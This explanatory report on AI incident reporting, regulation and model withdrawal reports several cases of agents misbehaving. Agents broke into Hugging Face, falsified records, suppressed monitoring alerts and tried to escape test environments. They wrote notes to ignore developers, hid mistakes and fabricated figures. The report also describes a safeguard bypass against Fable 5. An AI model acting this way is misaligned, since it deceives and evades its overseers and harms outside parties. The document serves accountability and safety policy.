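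OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It acknowledged in a footnote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings. Any investigator who depends on invitations will have this problem.

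The NTSB can demand evidence, choose what to examine and publish without the company's consent. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked OpenAI to give a neutral investigator "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. METR has also called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would reliably address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish basic facts sooner. Its six days at OpenAI produced a good investigation of the shorter kind.

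### Six more incidents and a set of deadlines

In a separate episode from the one at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson said its lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

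OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, and had considered it similar to cases it had already shared. It handled the break-in under its security incident procedure, which included notifying the victim. How staff classified an event therefore affected how soon outsiders learned of it. OpenAI conceded in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

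OpenAI published its own standard on 16 September 2026, together with six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. One model looked for other people's access keys online, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. Another, still unreleased, wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from developers. Models had also hidden mistakes, uploaded users' material to public websites without asking, and exchanged answers during training that was supposed to keep them apart.

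The earliest of these events happened the previous October. But OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the last six months. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI took at least four months to discover the October event. The wording may just be imprecise, but an incident report should say when the company discovered an event as well as when it happened, because the interval shows how quickly the company notices failures.

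Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then sort it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go on a slower track. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith and lets them report anonymously.

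If this procedure had existed in July, the break-in would probably have gone on the slower track because it involved Hugging Face. There are good reasons to wait in such cases, since publishing the details of a weakness before the victim has repaired it helps other attackers, and the victim may need time to find out what it lost. But OpenAI has set no fixed deadline for these cases, which are the ones most likely to hurt outsiders. It says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends. Making a short notice compulsory, with the technical details to follow, would mostly solve this problem without helping attackers much.

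### Counting incidents

Ten days after those disclosures, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. The unnamed sources counted failed attempts to get around a restriction as well as successful ones, and some incidents came from tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents were not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies, but OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and had been involved in a breach of an Australian government website.

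Companies run so many tests that they can find a large number of problems even when the rate is low. A company that finds a problem in 2 per cent of 500,000 test runs has 10,000 cases to review. That total is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, but it helps to estimate the work of reviewing. If a person needs 30 minutes for each case, the review takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one full-time reviewer. Companies will have to let software do most of the sorting, and a serious case that the software misclassifies may never reach a person.

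Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that when the model could not solve a task without escaping its isolated test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. Readers can compare this rate with the next model's, which they can't do with OpenAI's six accounts. But a rate doesn't explain how any one failure happened, so AI companies need to publish both rates and accounts of individual failures.

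AI companies have had more practice reporting what other people do with their models than reporting a model's misbehaviour in their own laboratories, which is harder to publish. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign, detected in mid-September, in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic didn't have to publish the report, and reports like it help defenders.

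Comparing companies' incident totals is close to meaningless for now because nobody has settled what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved question. A recurring failure could count once or every time it happens, so the wiki episode could be one incident or 18,000, and the break-in could be one or 700. The paper also reports that definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. A company with good monitoring and a broad definition will report more incidents than a careless rival and look worse as a result.

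### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state's central allegation is that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. By the state's count, the company had made 27 of those incidents public.

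The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the inquiry. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the material the company handed over in response to subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company pointed to its technical report, METR's investigation and its new framework as evidence of openness.

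California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways that produce much larger totals. The state also wants any profits from the alleged conduct and an order that OpenAI change its practices, and either would matter far more than the basic fine.

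### What the laws require

The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. California also has a law written for AI incidents, SB 53, and New York has passed a similar one, the RAISE Act. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions used in these rules.

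| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Same definition as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
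| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
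| Near misses | Only the deception clause | Only the deception clause | Not by themselves |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts in January 2027 | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

A separate part of the EU AI Act, Article 73, sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for reporting incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has moved to postpone the main rules for those systems.

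It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face meets the American definition. The clause on loss of control does not apply because the break-in killed and injured nobody, although OpenAI had plainly lost control. The deception clause might apply, since agents falsified parts of their records. That clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the company must judge first. The state's reporting duty may therefore not have covered the break-in, the most serious event of its kind that OpenAI has reported, and it almost certainly did not cover the warning in May.

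The European code covers the break-in better because it sets a deadline for reporting serious security breaches. But the EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and an internal research model did most of the damage. Lawmakers wrote the rules mainly for released products, while several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

An earlier version of New York's law tied incidents to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. That threshold would have produced almost no reports until a disaster had occurred, too late to help prevent it. The final, broader definition is an improvement, but it still leaves out most near misses, as NHTSA's definition of a crash left out Waymo's school bus violations.

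The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that at most seven (fewer than 30 per cent) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, and a country can have a reporting law that nobody enforces, so the true number may be lower.

### What other industries' reporting systems suggest

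*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), presented at the AI conference AAAI, examines how incident reports are collected in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines, dams and pesticides. It classifies the reporting systems by seven features, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and who can learn the reporter's name.

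Wei and Heim's most useful finding is that few reporting systems try both to help an industry learn and to hold companies responsible for harm. The two purposes call for opposite designs, as the FAA found when pilots would not confide in it. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems, one for voluntary reports and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit. Aviation already works this way, and the FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff.

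They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. An estimated 91 per cent of airliners' collisions with birds and other animals are reported to the FAA. Air traffic staff supply only 7 per cent of those reports, but they add information to another 7 per cent that someone else had already filed. Pesticides are a closer parallel to AI, because the harm can appear far from the manufacturer, and American agencies rely on doctors, farm workers and poison control centres to notice it. An AI company that reads only its own logs can likewise miss harm that appears elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

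Public databases of AI incidents already accept reports from anyone. Wei and Heim call them a good first step but note that they often lack the information needed to learn from a failure. Someone who reads in a newspaper about a model's harmful answer can report it, but can't find out which version of the model gave it or what the company's monitors detected. Only the company can supply those details, which again raises the question of what would make it report them honestly.

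### Protection from blame and penalties for lying

Denmark provides the best evidence that protection produces more reports. In 2001 it passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report near misses but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports in the year before the new system began and 980 in its first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a report by an international aviation working group. Near misses can't have become 65 times as common, so controllers must have left most of them unreported before. Since the law also made reporting compulsory, it's unclear how much of the rise came from the protection.

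The opposing argument is that companies tell the truth only when lying would hurt them. The Cruise case is evidence against simple versions of both arguments. Cruise faced fines under a compulsory reporting order, but still left out of its report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An amnesty would probably not have made it honest either. It stood to lose its permits and its customers' trust, and NHTSA could not have protected either one. Aviation's immunity would not have covered the crash anyway, because someone had been seriously hurt.

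The arithmetic of concealment helps to explain why liability failed. Suppose a company expects an honest report to cost it G, in lost sales and delays, and puts the chance that investigators will discover a false one at q. If it cares only about money, a fine F deters it from lying only when

qF > G.

If reporting an incident honestly would cost a company $20 million and the chance of getting caught hiding it is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter concealment. Cruise paid a total of $2 million in its two federal settlements. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which would be a weak deterrent for a company with billions in revenue.

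Raising the chance of discovery, q, is usually easier than raising the penalty, F, a hundredfold. The California DMV learned of Cruise's omission from another agency. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI knew the cause, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret even if it had wanted to. The wiki posts were on the public internet. When an incident stays inside a laboratory, no outsider sees it, so q depends almost entirely on employees and on whether an investigator can obtain the company's records without its permission.

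California's lawsuit may discourage voluntary reports. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure, a month earlier, that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at a rival company might reasonably advise publishing less. But if the state is right that OpenAI kept more than 50 incidents to itself, voluntary disclosure was already leaving the public poorly informed, and the state might never have learned the number without its subpoena power.

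The two arguments are easier to reconcile for AI than they appear, because they concern different people. The Danish law protected individual controllers, who gain nothing from a near miss. An AI company can profit from taking a risk, so general immunity for companies would reward some of the conduct a reporting system should discourage. An engineer who reports that a test has gone wrong should have full protection, whether the report goes to the employer or a government body, but the company should have much less. A regulator could promise not to use a prompt and accurate near-miss report as evidence against the company, while keeping penalties for actual harm and imposing heavy ones for false or missing reports.

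Nobody has tried this combination on AI companies, and the evidence from pilots and controllers may not carry over to them. It would also need a body that receives near-miss reports but has no power to punish, which is NASA's role in aviation. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services comes closest. It receives the reports while the attorney general enforces the law, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year. But it receives only reports of incidents that meet the law's narrow definition, and a yearly summary is slow. An annual summary would have delivered the United crew's warning too late for the TWA flight six weeks later, and AI companies also move quickly: OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to a cancelled GPT-6.1 within months.

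## Withdrawing or correcting an AI model after release

An incident report protects people only if the company then changes something. With a hosted model, which runs on the company's own computers and answers requests over the internet, the company can act within hours and has many options short of switching the model off. *Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out five kinds of correction, which limit who may use a model, how much they may use it, what it can do, what they may use it for, and whether anyone can use it at all. These were mostly proposals in 2023, but by the end of 2026 there were examples of every kind, and many of the examples came from one episode.

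### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

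According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic made the model available again the next day.

| What the company limits | How | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Blocks some users or admits only approved ones | Mythos 5 returned first to a set of approved US organisations |
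| How much they use it | Caps requests, users or applications | Subscribers could at first spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 |
| What it can do | Filters answers, shortens the model's memory or limits independent action | A new filter passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What it is for, and with which tools | Bans risky uses or cuts off tools such as web browsing | Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons |
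| Whether anyone can use it | Takes the model off the market | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable from 12 June |

Two of these examples fit only loosely. Anthropic gave no safety reason for the cap on use, and subscribers could pay for more. The Pentagon restriction was a condition Anthropic set on supplying its models, not a response to a fault. It was still costly for Anthropic. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using its products. For tools, the nearest case is OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training, but that applies before release.

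Anthropic maintains that the withdrawal achieved little. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but if it is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to another model that evening, while ordinary users went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

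### What to prepare before release

O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to do most of the work before an incident. A company would list the ways its model could contribute to a catastrophe, choose an observable threshold for each, and decide what to do if that threshold is reached. In their example, the threshold is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Managers then hold an emergency meeting. Customers whose work is critical to safety keep their access, and everybody else goes back to the previous model until engineers have fixed the problem.

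They also proposed a written plan that names who decides, and training for the staff who would carry it out. The company would warn customers in their contracts that it may restrict the model, and customers in dangerous trades would agree on a fallback, which could be an older model, conventional software or a person. Some responses have to be automatic. If a model writes out a method for making a pathogen, a filter has to stop the text before the user reads it, because the disclosure can't be undone afterwards.

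Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Several organisations could also have closed the road under the Florida footbridge before it collapsed, but none did. The difference is that Toyota expects workers to pull the cord without waiting for anyone else to agree. A company that gives several people or teams the power to stop a model needs to make the same expectation explicit.

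A company can restrict a released model narrowly only if it has built the controls beforehand. Anthropic had built some of them. It could pass a blocked request to an older model, so a programmer who set off the filter still got an answer. But it had no way to sort users by nationality, and little reason to expect it would need one, so an order about who could use the model led to a complete shutdown.

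### Users who want the old model back

A model is easiest to withdraw when it is new. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before customers had built much on either. They worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once other people relied on it for their work.

OpenAI faced that pressure in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because of overwhelming demand from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

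Before its second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o, OpenAI gave the newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Even so, that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share may also understate users' attachment to the model, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people were making their own substitutes.

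OpenAI didn't present either removal as a response to danger, so they are evidence about users' dependence on a model, not about how the company would act in an emergency. They suggest that notice and a good replacement make withdrawal much easier. They also show why a company shouldn't treat protests as evidence that a model is safe, since some users may have been fond of a trait that was bad for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing, and OpenAI had rolled back a flattering update to the same model in April 2025.

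Businesses mostly reach models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests directly. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, which avoided disrupting companies that had built products on it. If the model itself had a dangerous fault, OpenAI could not keep that access open, because the fault would reach the public through those products. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a full shutdown could break customers' applications, drive those customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

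Customers can reduce the damage when a model is withdrawn or changed. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), advised developers to write software that lets them switch models by changing a setting, and advised project managers to rehearse switching to a second supplier. Rehearsing is important because a replacement model can accept the same requests but return different outputs.

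### Remedies that change something else

A company can correct a model by adding an external filter or by training the model further. Adding a filter is quicker and leaves the model unchanged, but filters introduce their own errors.

To remedy the problem with Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter that blocked, in over 99 per cent of cases, the technique Amazon had reported. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that, after the model's return, users complained that it did worse on coding and refused basic biology questions. Such complaints can't be used to measure how much worse the service became, and Anthropic gave no figure for how many harmless requests were blocked.

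Such a figure matters because attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is an attack, and that a filter stops 99 per cent of attacks but blocks one harmless request in 1,000. In 10 million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 attacks and block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack stopped. Blocking that many is reasonable if it prevents a serious crime, but not if, as Anthropic believed here, the technique gave attackers nothing new.

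The 99 per cent figure should also be read with care, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A test of the filter should therefore repeat the original trick and also include people who keep trying and vary their approach. Anthropic expected that whatever got through would lack the detail an attacker needs, and it also watches for patterns of misuse.

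Retraining can have stranger effects because it alters the model itself. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The experiment introduced a fault rather than repairing one, so it doesn't show that repairs usually go wrong, but it does show that narrow training can affect behaviour well beyond the task being trained. Training OpenAI's o3 against covert actions was a repair, and it also made the model mention more often that it might be in a test.

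Retraining may only appear to remove a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that training a model on people's ratings steers it away from dangerous answers without deleting its ability to produce them, so someone may still find another way to get them.

A retrained model needs much the same validation as a new one, including the tests that the old version passed. Qin and colleagues checked four things about each upgrade to their simulated robots: whether the surrounding software could still use it, whether the existing safety rules still constrained it, whether its behaviour had drifted, and whether rollback still worked. They did not test language models, but the rollback check is easy to forget with any system because engineers usually do it only after they need to roll back.

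Retraining a model takes time, and users remain exposed to the fault until it is done. It is therefore sensible to restrict the model first, with a filter or a limit on its tools, and then take as long as necessary to retrain it. When Waymo had a problem with school buses, it instead relied on its fix and kept driving at school times.

Like a rollback, a correction doesn't undo harm already done. When OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, retraining the agents could not delete any copies people had saved. If a model wrote insecure code for a customer in March, repairing the model in April doesn't fix that code. Repairing a chatbot likewise doesn't reverse the harm to a user who stopped taking a medicine on its advice. The company can search its records and warn the people affected, much as a carmaker writes to owners, but only if it kept the records. Anthropic requires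 Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study attacks, and it admits that this has a real downside with customers.

### Weights that anyone can copy

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. If a company publishes the weights and later finds a fault, it can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but it can't change or delete the copies people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such open models from their scheme because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" on them.

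| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a dangerous user | The company closes the account | Nobody can |
| Adding a filter | Applies to every request the company chooses | Each operator decides, and can remove it |
| Replacing a faulty version | The company replaces it for everybody | Reaches only those who install the new one |
| Learning what went wrong | The company has its own records | The developer depends on reports from others |

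The developer therefore has to do its safety work before publication. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 per cent on a hacking test instead of 90.5, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. But its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the public still received a far better hacking tool than before. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which no developer would want to remove. Someone with the weights and suitable data could also try to train the missing material back in.

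Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, it could still have decided not to publish the weights. A developer could deliberately use such an interval to host the model, invite attacks on it and publish the weights only if nothing serious turned up. Twelve days would reveal common faults but few that are rare or slow to appear.

There is a good case for publishing weights anyway. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals without asking permission, and could repeat Anthropic's experiment with test recognition on it. Users can also repair the model themselves. A hospital that finds a fault in how an open model reads dosages can correct its own copy that week, then keep the version it has validated for as long as it likes. No supplier or foreign government can withdraw it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argued that countries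 that see Washington restrict access to the best models have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive partners.

These advantages apply mostly to accidents. The hospital will install a good repair because it wants its copy to be safe, but a criminal who uses a copy to attack computers will keep the version that works. Publishing weights is therefore easiest to defend when the worst plausible misuse is modest or when an equally capable model is already in circulation. If neither is true, the developer relies entirely on tests before release, and there is little reason to trust those, given how many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure.

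### What the law allows

In the European Union, the Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* sets out the Commission's strongest power, which is to request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before requesting that a provider reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The article doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal, although withdrawal is more drastic.

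The EU AI Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply and recall as taking out of service what people already have, though lawmakers wrote both definitions for AI systems, not models. Once a model's weights are published, the Commission could plausibly stop further supply within Europe, but it has no practical way to take existing copies out of service.

The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and require access to a model for testing. According to Cornelißen, it can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for giving misleading answers or refusing access. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

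On 11 September a Commission spokesman, asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December the Commission had announced no such order. It had sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all, because the agents escaped during testing and the Act exempts research.

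The United States has no comparable statute for AI models, yet its government has already forced a withdrawal. It did so in June through export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, whether or not it is defective. *Fable's Return and Fallout* called the order the first government action to suspend general access to a model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that by the start of July the government had also asked OpenAI for a milder restriction, limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

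Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law by Congress. The company objected that a narrow bypass did not justify "recalling a commercial model", and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

### Compared with recalling a car

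American vehicle recalls have an established procedure, which makes the gaps in both AI regimes easier to see.

| | US vehicle recall | EU AI Act, Article 93 | US order on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety defect or a breach of a federal standard | Necessity; for risk reduction, also an evaluation | A national security concern, with no details in the letter |
| Notice | The company tells the regulator and the owners, in public filings | The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company | Immediate effect; Anthropic told its users the same day |
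| Remedy | A free repair, replacement or refund | Whatever the Commission requests, or commitments it makes binding | None in the order; Anthropic built a filter while working with the government |
| Proof of completion | The company reports how many vehicles have the remedy | No fixed measure | A government centre tested the filter before the models returned |

The order on Fable 5 falls furthest short of a car recall in explaining what triggered it. A carmaker can read the regulator's description of a defect, dispute it with evidence and check its other vehicles for the same fault. Anthropic had to guess what the government was worried about, and its competitors learned even less about whether their own models had the problem. It was reasonable to keep the bypass secret while it still worked, but the government could have described the kind of harm it feared without explaining the method.

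The European procedure allows more discussion, which suits a disputed or slowly developing risk, and the Commission can make a company's offer binding without a long legal fight. Discussion would be too slow for a model that is already helping with an attack, but it is optional, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency.

In one way, the Fable 5 case provided better evidence for the fix than a vehicle recall does. NHTSA doesn't test a software remedy before the company installs it, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. The public knows only from Anthropic's account that the center found both extraordinarily strong. That finding about the old safeguards seems at odds with the department's earlier order to take the models off the market.

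The number of updated units is little evidence that a remedy works, for a hosted model as for Waymo's software. A useful proof of completion would give the failure rate before and after the remedy, measured on attempts to cause the failure that the engineers had not seen when they built the remedy. It would also give the share of harmless requests that the remedy blocks. An outside body would repeat the measurement some months later, once attackers have had time to adapt.
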